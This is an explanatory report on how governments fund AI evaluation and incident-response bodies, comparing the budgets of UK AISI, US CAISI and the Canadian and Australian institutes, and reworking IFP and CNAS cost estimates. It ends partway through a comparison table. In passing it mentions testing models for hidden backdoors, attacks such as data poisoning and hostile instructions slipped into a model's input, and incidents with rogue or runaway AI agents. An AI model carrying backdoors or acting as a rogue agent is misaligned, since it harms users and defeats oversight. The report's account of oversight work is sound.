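# How governments fund AI evaluation and incident-response bodies

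## What these bodies do and how public budgets work

An AI evaluation body is a public organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, security weaknesses and reliability. An AI incident-response body is one that receives reports of serious AI failures or misuse, assesses them, coordinates the response or investigates afterwards. Governments began to set up evaluation bodies in 2023. Two prominent ones are the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Some policy researchers want CAISI to handle AI emergencies as well.

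### UK AISI and CAISI

The UK government launched what is now the AI Security Institute at the Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit in November 2023, building on a team called the Frontier AI Taskforce. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* described it as the first state-backed organisation for advanced AI safety, with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, gave it its present name at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the defence-industry association ADS. A ministerial statement to Parliament narrowed its remit to serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and left bias and freedom of speech to other teams. The institute used to be part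 of the science and technology department, but the government's website now lists it under the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, so tracing its budget over time requires both departments' accounts.

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025, and NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay within the agency. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name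 used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The main cost estimates for the centre predate this change and use the name CAISI.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official page, lists tasks that include making voluntary agreements with AI developers, running unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and assessing foreign systems for hidden backdoors. The centre also represents US interests in international standards. Two of the five focus areas NIST (2026) listed for it in March concern wider use of American AI, so an increase in the centre's budget does not necessarily fund more safety testing.

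### What evaluation involves

Testers first need access to the model. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) includes a comparison between AI testing and US car crash tests, but road-safety officials can buy the cars they test. Many of the strongest AI models run only on their developers' computers, and in the US the developers decide whether to give the government access. CAISI made agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026 to test models before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Open-weight models are easier to access because anyone can download their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. NIST lists an April 2026 evaluation of one such model, China's DeepSeek V4 Pro.

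Testing costs also vary widely with the access a test needs. A tester can send questions to a model over the internet with ordinary equipment. Some tests need the model's weights, and the body must then host the model on its own machines and guard it against theft by foreign intelligence services. This requirement explains much of the set-up cost in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a Federation of American Scientists (FAS) memo that proposes an enlarged CAISI with emergency duties.

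The next task is to build the tests. A test of whether a model can help with biological weapons needs biologists to write realistic problems, engineers to turn them into tasks a model can attempt, and often classified knowledge from another agency. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that estimated the cost of CAISI's work task by task, expects finished tests to run for many years before they need major updates. A body could then hire many engineers at the start and later move them to other work. IFP's expectation looks optimistic for tests of dangerous abilities, because once every new model passes a test, its results no longer distinguish them and someone has to build a harder one. IFP also treats testing for backdoors and for resistance to attack as an open research problem, which could require many more staff.

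A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the surrounding software that gives it tools and lets it work in steps, so evaluators try several setups to find the best the model can do. They then read the record of its work, which may run to hundreds of pages, because a model can fail when the question is faulty, or succeed by brute force without the ability the test was meant to measure.

The last step is reporting results to ministers, other agencies, the developer or the public. For example, the AI Security Institute recently found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Such findings help governments estimate how long they have to prepare once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model. They are useful only if they reach the people who do the preparing, so evaluation bodies also need staff for briefings,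 publications and meetings.

### What incident response involves

*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written by one official from NIST's information technology laboratory and one from CAISI, proposes dividing AI incidents into two categories. The first covers attacks on AI systems, such as stealing a model, poisoning its training data or slipping hostile instructions into its input. The second covers harm from misuse or malfunction, such as a criminal using a model to help make a weapon, or a system failing while it controls critical infrastructure. The division matters for a budget because cybersecurity agencies already have procedures for the first category, so a new body may need to add little there and a good deal for the second.

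The work starts with intake, which means deciding which events count, providing a secure way to report them and reading the reports. Staff then assess how serious the incident is, whether the harm is still spreading and who needs to know. For a serious malfunction, they may have to reproduce the failure, which requires the same experts and computers as evaluation. The FAS memo proposes that the head of the enlarged centre send warnings directly to the president and the National Security Council.

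Coordination means getting the developer, the organisations that use the system and the relevant agencies to contain the damage and restore service. The companies do much of the hands-on work because they control the systems. Afterwards, investigators try to establish why the incident happened. FAS suggests that the government consider a reporting system with subpoena powers, like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Subpoenas would let investigators demand records that a company did not want to hand over.

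A proposal can fund the intake of incident reports without funding the response to incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguished the two in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), its slides for a NIST workshop. It defined reporting as formally notifying an authority after the event, and response as working in real time to contain an incident and recover from it. It warned that a legal duty to report does not substitute for the ability to respond. The Forum's members would be under that duty, so they have an interest in the argument, but the distinction holds because an office with three analysts can receive a report of a runaway system and have no means of containing it.

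The US government has so far worked mainly on guidance. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked NIST, including CAISI, to help bring AI into the standards and methods of existing incident-response teams. More than 400 people attended the resulting workshop in May 2026. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), work remains on evidence collection, information sharing and clarifying who is responsible for what. Townsend's *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that in October NIST and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents with rogue AI agents. Guidance costs a government little beyond its writers' time because the organisations that follow it pay for their own readiness, whereas a public body that responds to incidents itself has to pay for readiness every year.

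### Why the two kinds of work cost money differently

Evaluation work is steady, with peaks when developers offer new models for testing before release. Between releases, staff build tests, study earlier results and write guidance. When a new model arrives, the same staff may have a few weeks to run all their tests. The companies choose the dates, and two may release in the same month. The body can keep spare staff for the peaks, hire contractors, or test some models less before they are released. Spending still follows output fairly closely, and a finance ministry can ask what each evaluation cost.

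Incident-response bodies have to be ready before an incident happens. Guidance from Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable", though nobody can say when they will come. Staff must be on call, with access to models and secure equipment already in place. Keeping one duty officer at a desk at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each, and holidays, illness and training raise that to about five. Their salaries are the same in a year with ten emergencies as in a year with none, so cost per incident is a poor measure of such a body, and a quiet year makes its budget an easy target for cuts.

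In IFP's account, the government lacked that readiness in spring 2026. After Anthropic and OpenAI released models with a sharp jump in hacking ability, the White House hastily assembled a task force and financial officials called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Anthropic's model. IFP uses this episode to argue for a larger CAISI, though more money alone might not have secured that access. Still, access agreements take time to negotiate, so a body has to negotiate them before an emergency.

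One organisation can use the same experts for both evaluation and incident response, so it needs fewer of them. The saving is limited because a major incident takes evaluators away from their tests for as long as it lasts.

### The terms in a budget proposal

Suppose the US government creates a Model Testing Office. All its figures are invented.

| Item | How the Office arrives at it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
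| Staff | 50 posts × $200,000 salary × 1.8 | $18 million a year |
| Computing | Running tests on rented and owned machines | $4 million a year |
| Contracts | Outside specialists | $3 million a year |
| **Operating budget** | Sum of the three items above | **$25 million a year** |
| **Set-up cost** | Secure computing $20 million, premises $8 million, recruitment $2 million | **$30 million, once** |

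The *operating budget* is what the Office needs each year to keep working. The *set-up cost* is what it spends once, before it is fully working. An official could report the Office's cost in its first full year as $55 million including set-up, or $25 million without it. Over five years, the total including set-up is $155 million, an average of $31 million a year.

The 50 posts are *full-time equivalents*, or FTEs, so the Office might fill them with 40 full-time and 20 half-time staff. Multiplying salary by 1.8 gives the *loaded staff cost*, which includes benefits and overheads such as buildings and administration. A $200,000 salary therefore becomes a cost of $360,000. IFP uses this multiplier for CAISI and takes it from NIST's accounts, where the ratio of internal operating costs to salaries was 1.78 in the 2025 budget year. A budget that covered only the 50 salaries would come to $10 million,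 which is enough for about 28 people at loaded cost. A round-the-clock duty desk with five posts would add $1.8 million a year.

US federal funding involves two kinds of law. An *authorisation* creates a programme and may name a funding level, but it provides no money. An *appropriation* lets an agency spend a stated sum. Congress might authorise $40 million a year for the Office for five years, which newspapers would report as a $200 million programme, but appropriate only $20 million for the first year. The Office would then be $5 million short of its operating budget, the cost of about 14 posts, and would have nothing for set-up. The *president's budget request* comes before either law and is a proposal that Congress can raise, cut or ignore. Policy plans have even less force. IFP points out that the AI Action Plan, the source of many of CAISI's tasks, recommends actions to agencies without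 binding them.

Appropriations usually cover one *fiscal year*, the government's budget year. The US fiscal year starts on 1 October and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal year 2027 (FY2027) began on 1 October 2026. The British government's year runs from April to March, so US and British figures for "2026" can cover periods that start six months apart.

Congress often misses the October deadline. It then passes a *continuing resolution*, a stopgap law that extends earlier funding levels. If Congress means to raise the Office's budget to $25 million in FY2028 but doesn't agree until the end of December 2027, the Office receives $5 million for those three months instead of the $6.25 million it had planned for. Agencies generally may not start new projects under a continuing resolution, so the Office also has to delay work on the secure computing room. A body that had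 no appropriation the year before gets no money from a continuing resolution unless Congress writes in an exception.

If an emergency arises in the middle of the year, Congress can pass a *supplemental appropriation*, which adds money to the regular one. The parent department may also be able to *reprogramme* funds, which means taking money from one activity to fund another. Reprogramming is usually faster.

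A *multi-year settlement* fixes funding for several years at once. The British Treasury sets departments' budgets this way in its spending reviews, and each department then divides its share among bodies such as UK AISI. Congress can do something similar by making an appropriation available for more than one year. With $75 million over three years, the Office could sign a long lease and order equipment that takes 18 months to arrive. A five-year authorisation doesn't guarantee funding, because Congress still has to provide the money each year. For its enlarged CAISI, FAS recommends a five-year authorisation and, for stability, a multi-year appropriation with the centre's own line in the budget.

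### What a proposal has to answer

A proposal to fund one of these bodies has to specify its tasks, their cost, who will pay and for how long. The other answers depend on the tasks. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million a year for a minimal version and $84 million for everything in the Action Plan that concerns readiness. FAS, which adds emergency response and a highly secure facility, estimates $67 million to $155 million a year after set-up. These totals cover different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't show that IFP and FAS disagree about prices.

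The cost should separate set-up money from operating money and specify whether staff costs include benefits and overheads. The source of the money matters because a new appropriation, a transfer from another programme and a gift from an AI company make the body dependent on different people. A sum cannot be judged without the period it covers. The Model Testing Office could run for four years on $100 million if its computers and premises already existed, but for less than three if it had to build them.

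## What existing bodies receive

Official figures for the UK's AI Security Institute differ because they measure different things. The institute had £66 million for one financial year and £240 million for the following four. A third figure, more than £1.5 billion, is the value of computers that belong to other programmes. Figures for the US centre range from $10 million to $55 million for a single year. To compare these bodies, or to judge a proposal against them, an analyst first has to work out what each one can spend in a year on its own work.

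### How to find a body's annual budget

An analyst looking for a body's funding starts with the document that provides the money. In the US, this is the appropriation and its joint explanatory statement, in which the House and Senate committees tell agencies how to divide the sums in the law. In Britain, it is the department's plan for dividing its spending-review settlement. Press releases and news reports help locate these documents, but they often leave out the period the money covers or a qualifying phrase.

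The wording can matter as much as the amount. An agency may spend less than $10 million if the wording is "up to $10 million" and more if it is "no less than $10 million", so readers can't determine actual spending from either phrase.

Yearly figures, if the plan gives them, are better than an average. New bodies often receive less in their first year, when they have few staff, so a four-year total divided by four may not match what the body gets in any year. Launch grants and loans need a separate line because they may not recur.

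The body may also pass part of its budget to outside researchers, or use staff and computers that somebody else pays for. For example, the invented Model Testing Office has an operating budget of $25 million. It gives $5 million to universities, uses $6 million worth of time on another agency's supercomputer, and borrows five experts whose home agencies keep paying them, at a loaded cost of $1.8 million. The Office then has $27.8 million of resources for its own work, but only $20 million of that comes from its own budget. A body with the same budget that gave no grants and borrowed no resources would have $25 million.

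The last check is against actual spending. British departments publish their *outturn*, the amount they spent in the year, and US agencies report *obligations*, the amount they legally committed. Both figures are published after the year ends, so a plan is usually the best figure available for the current year.

### United States

Congress provided up to $10 million in direct funding for the US centre in FY2024, the centre's first year. For FY2025 it passed a full-year continuing resolution with no new instruction for the centre, so up to $10 million is the most reasonable figure for that year too.

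The joint explanatory statement for FY2026, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, gives NIST "up to $10,000,000" to expand its AI work through CAISI. The Senate passed the bill on 15 January 2026, three and a half months into the fiscal year and after a record-breaking government shutdown. Congress raised NIST's total funding by $392 million, to $1.85 billion, but left CAISI's ceiling unchanged. CAISI could therefore receive at most about half of one per cent of NIST's funding.

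The bill also requires agencies to send the appropriations committees a spending plan within 45 days of enactment. That plan is a better guide to how much NIST meant to give the centre than the ceiling is.

The centre's one other source of money was the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that pays for agencies' technology projects and usually expects them to repay some or all of the cost. In 2024 it awarded $10 million for the centre, which IFP describes as a loan spread over FY2025 and FY2026. The money was for evaluation tools, tests of models and safeguards, and good practice for federal agencies that adopt AI, a narrower purpose than CAISI's present remit. The award predates the AI Action Plan and the centre's change of name, but IFP counts it towards CAISI's budget because the work overlaps with the Action Plan's tasks.

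The fund agrees repayment terms with each agency in writing, and the share to be repaid varies between projects. Repaying all $10 million over five years from the centre's own money would cost NIST $2 million a year, a fifth of the centre's appropriation, while an award with little to repay would be close to a grant. Without reading the agreement, an analyst can't tell how much of the award to count as income.

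Four figures for CAISI's current funding circulate, and they measure different things:

- $10 million is the most that Congress allowed NIST to spend on CAISI from the FY2026 appropriation.
- $11 million is the base in the president's request for FY2027, which is the cost of existing work before the administration adds anything new. Agencies normally adjust a base for pay rises and other higher costs, which may explain the extra million.
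- $15 million is IFP's estimate of what CAISI had in FY2026. It consists of the $10 million ceiling and half of the Technology Modernization Fund award.
- $55 million is the least that Congress told NIST to spend on AI research and measurement across the whole agency.

People tend to drop the qualifying phrases when they repeat these figures. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, organised a letter to House appropriators that described $55 million for NIST's AI work "with $10 million allocated" to CAISI, although the $10 million was a ceiling. In the letter, the $10 million is part of the $55 million, which would leave at least $45 million for NIST's other AI teams. IFP signed the letter and also published the $15 million figure. The two are consistent because the letter covers only appropriations.

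Of the four figures, $15 million is the best for comparing what each body could do in FY2026. It is probably too high, since NIST could spend less than the ceiling and IFP assumes the loan is split evenly between two years. But it leaves out related work elsewhere in NIST. IFP notes that much of CAISI's remit now overlaps with the AI work of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, so CAISI may benefit from research outside its own budget.

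The $10 million figure is a better measure of lasting support, because the loan was due to run out at the end of FY2026, on 30 September. If the appropriation stayed the same and nothing replaced the loan, the centre would have a third less to spend in FY2027.

The budget also limits staff numbers. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for about 28, leaving CAISI nothing for computing, contracts or other expenses. Staff on loan from other agencies would be additional.

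### United Kingdom

In 2023, the British government provided £100 million in start-up money, rather than an annual budget, for the taskforce that became the institute. The June 2025 spending review set the institute's current funding. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported that the institute would receive £240 million, as part of £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan.

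In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then the institute's parent, published yearly funding figures of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the four years to 2029/30 (DSIT, 2025). According to a footnote, the funding reflected "planned activity to maintain current operations".

The institute's funding falls 9 per cent, from £66 million in 2025/26 to a constant £60 million a year, which buys less each year as prices rise. If inflation ran at 2 per cent, £60 million in 2029/30 would be worth about £55 million in 2025/26 prices, 16 per cent less than the original £66 million. Apart from Britain's contribution to EU programmes, the institute's is the only line in the same table that is lower in 2029/30 than in 2025/26. The National Measurement System, which funds work much like NIST's, rises from £130 million to £145 million.

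DSIT warned that these figures were a guide. It planned to move money between years, take money from programmes that underspent and give more to those that were doing well. The figures also cover only research and development budgets, so they would exclude any spending on the institute's offices or administrative staff that the department charged to another budget.

The £66 million is a planned figure, and actual spending is harder to establish. DSIT (2026), the department's annual report and accounts for 2025/26, includes a chart that divides total spending of £15.5 billion between bodies and budget areas. Some areas are as small as £8 million, but the chart does not list the institute separately. The institute was a directorate of the department, without separate legal status, so its spending is included in a broader category.

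The accounts show how far spending can differ from plans. The October 2025 plan allocated £184 million for 2025/26 to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a government funder of high-risk science. The chart shows it spent £152 million, 17 per cent less, even though DSIT published the plan halfway through the year. This doesn't mean the AI Security Institute had a shortfall of the same size, but a young organisation trying to recruit scarce experts could easily spend less than its budget.

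According to the accounts, the institute had "over a 100 technical staff" by the end of 2025/26 and had tested more than 30 models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole organisation at roughly 100 employees. The official count is the better guide, and it excludes the policy, operations and strategy teams. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, a ratio it considers in line with the British institute, so 100 technical staff would imply 110 to 117 people in total.

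In the summer of 2026, the new government of Andy Burnham decided to disband DSIT. Computer Weekly reported that members of the House of Lords asked what would happen to science and technology funding during the change. One of them, Lionel Tarassenko, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months and asked for reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum. When a British government moves a function between departments, the budget normally moves too, and Parliament approves the transfer in the *Supplementary Estimates*, the revised spending plans it receives near the end of the financial year. Those documents should show whether the full £60 million for 2026/27 reached the Cabinet Office.

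The other change is an additional £120 million for the institute, which the government announced on 24 October in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The announcement does not say what period this money covers, although it describes another item, research on AI and jobs, as £10 million per year. The increase would raise the institute's £60 million annual budget by half if spread over four years, and double it if spent in two. Until the government publishes a yearly breakdown, the increase is best listed separately from the annual budget.

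### Canada, Australia and others

Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year. The institute's budget is easy to confuse with that of the US centre, because both bodies are abbreviated CAISI and each has a budget of about 10 million dollars a year in its own currency.

Australia's institute is newer and smaller. The government announced it in November 2025, and Dudley-Nicholson, in *AI on a budget*, reported on a Senate hearing about its funding. It has A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million in the first year and an average of A$8.8 million in each of the other three. It was still recruiting at the time of the hearing. Tim Ayres, the minister responsible, told senators that the institute would monitor and test AI and make recommendations, but would not act as a regulator. It sits inside the industry department, an arrangement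 Ayres compared to the British and Canadian ones.

Several other governments placed their bodies inside larger organisations. The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission. Japan set up its institute within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, South Korea chose a state electronics research institute, and Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. India created its institute under a national AI programme that also pays for computing and skills. A host's total budget doesn't show how much the body inside it receives, just as NIST's $1.85 billion doesn't show how much CAISI receives. An analyst has to find the body's own line in the host's accounts before comparing it with the British or US figures.

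### The budgets side by side

The table converts pounds at about $1.34, the rate implied by Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which gave the October increase of £120 million as $161 million. It converts Canadian and Australian dollars at a rounded rate of 70 US cents, which is close enough to show the scale.

| Body | Sum and period | Annual average | US dollars a year | Staff | What the sum includes |
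|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | Up to $10 million for FY2026, plus half of a $10 million loan | $15 million | $15 million | About 43 at most, if all the money went on staff (calculated) | Direct appropriation and loan; excludes NIST's other AI work |
| UK AISI, 2025/26 | £66 million for one year | £66 million | $89 million at $1.34, October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, plus other teams | Planned research and development budget; excludes national supercomputers |
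| UK AISI, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £240 million over four years | £60 million | $80 million at $1.34, October 2026 | As above at the start of the period | As above; excludes the extra £120 million |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years | C$10 million | About $7 million at $0.70, working rate | – | Multi-year commitment |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million over four years | A$7.5 million | About $5 million at $0.70, working rate | Still recruiting | Multi-year commitment; A$3.5 million in the first year |

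The British and US budget years start six months apart, so US FY2026 covered half of Britain's 2025/26 and half of its 2026/27. Half of each British budget adds up to £63 million, or about $85 million. Over those 12 months, the British institute therefore had more than five times as much money as the US centre, or more than eight times as much excluding the loan.

These ratios depend on the exchange rate. At $1.25 to the pound, £60 million would be $75 million instead of $80 million, a difference equal to half of CAISI's annual appropriation. Market rates also don't account for differences in pay. If British officials are paid less than Americans with the same skills, the same money hires more staff in London, and the gap in working capacity is wider than the gap in funding. Comparing staff numbers would avoid this problem, but it would require an official count of all staff at both bodies.

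Despite these uncertainties, Britain spends far more than the other three under any reasonable choice of exchange rate or period. The order of the US, Canada and Australia is less certain, because without its loan the US centre has about the same budget as the Canadian one.

### Where comparisons go wrong

The Australian hearing shows how easily funding periods get mixed up. Dudley-Nicholson's report compares Australia's A$29.9 million over four years with Britain's annual budget of A$120 million (roughly £60 million) and Canada's $50 million over five years. The report gives the period for each figure, but someone who remembered only the amounts would think Britain spends four times as much as Australia and Canada well over 50% more. On annual averages, Britain spends 16 times as much as Australia, and Canada's lead is much smaller than the totals suggest.

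The British institute's £100 million in 2023 was launch money for building an organisation from nothing, and the later £60 million is an annual budget for keeping it running. Treating the launch money as a yearly budget is the opposite mistake, and it makes the government appear to have cut the budget by 40 per cent. For a proposal to create a new body, launch money is a useful comparison for set-up costs, and the later annual budget is the right one for running costs.

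Governments also announce the same money more than once. The £240 million appeared in the spending review of June 2025, in DSIT's plan that October and in its accounts of July 2026, where the department called it "continued investment". Counting each mention separately would give £720 million. The £120 million of October 2026 is different because the Treasury described it as additional.

Funding for related work causes a similar problem. The October 2026 package included £415 million for four items under the heading of AI security: £120 million for the institute, £165 million for protection against biological threats, £60 million for cyber defence and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The other three programmes may well make Britain safer from AI-enabled attacks, but they do not pay for the institute's tests. The $55 million for NIST's AI work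 is the American equivalent.

Grants are harder to adjust for. On its website, the AI Security Institute mentions more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers, but does not give the period they cover. If the institute paid all of this from its own budget in a single year, grants would account for almost a quarter of the £66 million. Over three years, the share would be under 8 per cent. The institute also refers to an "ability to mobilize" the money, so part of it may come from other funders of its joint research programmes. An analyst can note that the budget includes some grants, but has no good basis for subtracting a particular sum.

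Grants make it harder to estimate how many staff or tests a budget pays for, although outside research can be as useful as work by civil servants. Dividing the institute's £66 million by 100 technical staff gives £660,000 each, far more than even a senior government researcher would cost, because the budget also covers other staff, computing, contracts and grants. A country that budgeted £660,000 for each of 50 testers would be budgeting for the same mix of spending, including parts it might not want.

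Computing creates a larger distortion. The institute has priority access to machines in the national AI Research Resource and the British supercomputer programme worth more than £1.5 billion, about 23 times its 2025/26 budget. Adding the full £1.5 billion to the institute's resources would greatly overstate them, because other parts of the science budget pay for the machines and many other researchers use them. Leaving the machines out is also misleading. A country without them would have to use its evaluation body's own budget to rent or buy computing, so £60 million a year would pay for less there than it does in Britain.

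The right adjustment is the cost of the computing the institute actually uses. If the machines last five years and the institute uses 2 per cent of their time, its share would be worth £6 million a year before electricity and maintenance, or a tenth of its annual budget. At 10 per cent, it would be worth £30 million. A government that wants to learn from the British example should therefore ask how many hours the institute uses the machines, which is more informative than their price.

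A body can also receive staff who don't appear in its budget. IFP mentions two ways to bring people to CAISI without new posts. A partner agency can lend an employee and keep paying the salary, or CAISI can temporarily take on someone from a university, a state government or another outside organisation, with the two sides agreeing who pays. At IFP's figure, ten people on loan would be worth about $3.5 million a year, nearly a quarter of CAISI's $15 million, but their home agencies could ask for them back.

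## Estimating annual running costs

The budgets of existing bodies reflect what their governments were willing to pay. An analyst can estimate what a body needs by listing its tasks, assigning staff to each, multiplying the number of posts by the loaded staff cost, and adding support staff, contracts and computing. Two Washington think tanks have published estimates of this kind for CAISI. In November 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated the annual cost at $59.2 million. In 2026, IFP estimated it at $26 million for a limited centre and $84 million for a fully equipped one.

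### From tasks to a total

Suppose the fictional Model Testing Office has to test 12 models a year for three risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons and hidden backdoors. That makes 36 tests. If each takes 20 person-weeks, including reading the records of the model's work and writing a report, the Office needs 720 person-weeks a year. An employee works about 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training. Dividing 720 by 44 gives 16.4, which the Office rounds up to 17 posts. It estimates the staff needed for its other tasks in the same way.

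| Task | Basis | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Running tests | 36 tests × 20 weeks ÷ 44 weeks | 17 |
| Building and updating tests | Five engineers and specialists for each risk | 15 |
| Following new models and research | Fixed team | 5 |
| Briefings, publications and agreements with developers | Fixed team | 6 |
| Management and support | One for every six posts above | 7 |
| **Total** | | **50** |

At a loaded cost of $360,000 per post, the 50 posts come to $18 million a year. The table gives a basis for each number, so a finance ministry can dispute the steps one at a time. For example, if a test takes 30 person-weeks, the Office needs 25 testers instead of 17, and its staff cost rises by about $2.9 million, not counting any extra support staff.

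The 17 testers are enough if models arrive evenly through the year. If four models arrived within eight weeks, testing all of them in that time would take 30 people. A proposal should state whether its headcount is based on average or peak demand.

Contracts need their own list, which should include human baselines because they are easy to overlook. A human baseline is the score that skilled people get on the same tasks as a model, and it helps readers judge the model's score. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, notes that most benchmarks of AI research ability have no human baseline, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. A 40-hour attempt by someone who costs as much as an Office employee would cost about $6,900. Three attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $2.1 million, more than two-thirds of the Office's $3 million contract budget.

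The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, expects a reliable cost estimate to be comprehensive, well documented, accurate and credible. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Appendix B Guidance & Best Practices* (2024) gives these criteria and a 12-step method to agencies applying for money from the fund. Documentation is the easiest of the four criteria to check in a think tank's estimate, because a reader can try to redo the calculations.

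### The CNAS estimate

The CNAS figure comes from an appendix by Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. They assume a salary of $190,000 for every post. To this they add 30 per cent for benefits such as insurance and pensions, based on figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and 50 per cent for overheads:

$190,000 × (1 + 0.30 + 0.50) = $190,000 × 1.8 = $342,000

Some organisations charge overheads on salary and benefits together, which would make the multiplier 1.3 × 1.5 = 1.95 and the cost of a post $370,500. This would add almost $2.9 million a year for 100 posts. The lower multiplier looks right for CAISI, because it is close to the ratio in NIST's accounts.

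Egan and colleagues then divide 100 posts between seven groups:

| Item | Posts | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Experts on particular risks | 35 | $11.97 million |
| General evaluation and AI scientists | 20 | $6.84 million |
| Information security specialists | 10 | $3.42 million |
| Leadership | 5 | $1.71 million |
| Liaison with companies, agencies and other countries | 10 | $3.42 million |
| Operations and legal | 10 | $3.42 million |
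| Other | 10 | $3.42 million |
| **All staff** | **100** | **$34.2 million** |
| Contracts, grants, events and travel | | $20 million |
| Computing | | $5 million |
| **Total** | | **$59.2 million** |

(The original table has $3.40 million for information security, a slip that doesn't affect the total.)

Of the 35 risk experts, ten work on cyber, ten on biology, ten on Chinese Communist Party influence in models, and five on other threats from foreign adversaries. This split reflects American policy in 2025, and another country could reasonably choose a different one. A government with little interest in the politics of Chinese models could drop those ten posts and save $3.4 million, or move them to biology at no extra cost.

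The staff cost calculation is easy to reproduce, but the reasons for the headcount are harder to find. The table includes no workload estimates, so a reader can't tell how many models ten cyber experts would test in a year, and it gives no purpose for the ten "other" posts. The $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel is a third of the total and would pay for another 58 employees, but it isn't broken down. Egan and colleagues also recommend regular exercises for AI emergencies and a full-time board to review incidents, but their table has no separate line for either.

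### The IFP estimate

IFP took the tasks assigned to CAISI in the AI Action Plan and by the commerce secretary, and grouped them into four workstreams. It estimated staff numbers by interviewing people at leading evaluation organisations, then compared the results with bodies such as UK AISI. It assumed a salary of $195,200 and multiplied it by 1.8 to get a cost of $351,360 per post. Dividing each workstream's cost by that figure gives the approximate number of posts.

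| Workstream | Annual cost | Posts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| **Total** | **$52.0 million** | **148** |

Building tests and writing standards takes almost half the money. IFP kept this figure down by assigning few people to tests of general ability, because companies already do these well. It also assumed that the Department of Homeland Security or the Department of Energy would contribute to tests that involve chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons. If those departments have no budget for their share, CAISI will have to pay for it or do without the tests.

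The limited version of CAISI, at $26 million, would run core tests on new American and foreign models, do basic research on foreign adoption of AI, keep a small team for international standards and hold two meetings a year with outside groups. It would lack the capacity to work with DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), run hackathons or bring AI incidents into industry's response standards. The equipped version, at $84 million, could do all of this, run more tests more often, and help set up a centre where banks, utilities and other infrastructure companies report AI-enabled attacks.

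The four workstreams add up to $52.0 million, $32 million short of the total. IFP covers the difference with four additions:

1. Leadership, operations, briefing and other support staff, at one for every six to ten technical staff
2. A further 10 per cent of staff cost for other overheads
3. Contracts and grants, at 10 per cent of the sum so far
4. Computing, at 8 per cent of the same sum

With one support post for every six others, support staff cost $8.7 million and the total is $78.7 million. With one for every ten, the total is $74.2 million. Neither reaches $84 million. Working backwards from the published total gives the amount for support staff that would make the sum come out:

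$84 million ÷ (1.10 × 1.18) − $52.0 million = $12.7 million

That is about 36 support posts for 148 others, or roughly one to four. The calculation uses rounded figures and applies the percentages in the order IFP describes, so it doesn't prove that IFP made a mistake. IFP may have applied its ratio to each support team separately. Two teams, each with one post for every eight technical staff, would bring the total to $84.4 million. Anyone reusing the $84 million figure should first check the number of support posts in IFP's published cost spreadsheet. In its summary, IFP describes $84 million as "at least" what CAISI needs, but in its appendix it describes the figure as "up to" the net cost.

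By the same calculation, the limited version would have 57 posts, including support, at a staff cost of about $20 million. At these rates, CAISI's $15 million for FY2026 would pay for about 33 people after overheads, contracts and computing, or about 43 if all of it went on staff.

### Why the two totals differ

| Annual cost | CNAS | IFP, equipped (calculated from its total) |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $34.2 million (100 posts) | $64.7 million (about 184 posts) |
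| Additional overheads | – | $6.5 million |
| Contracts and grants | $20.0 million (with events and travel) | $7.1 million |
| Computing | $5.0 million | $5.7 million |
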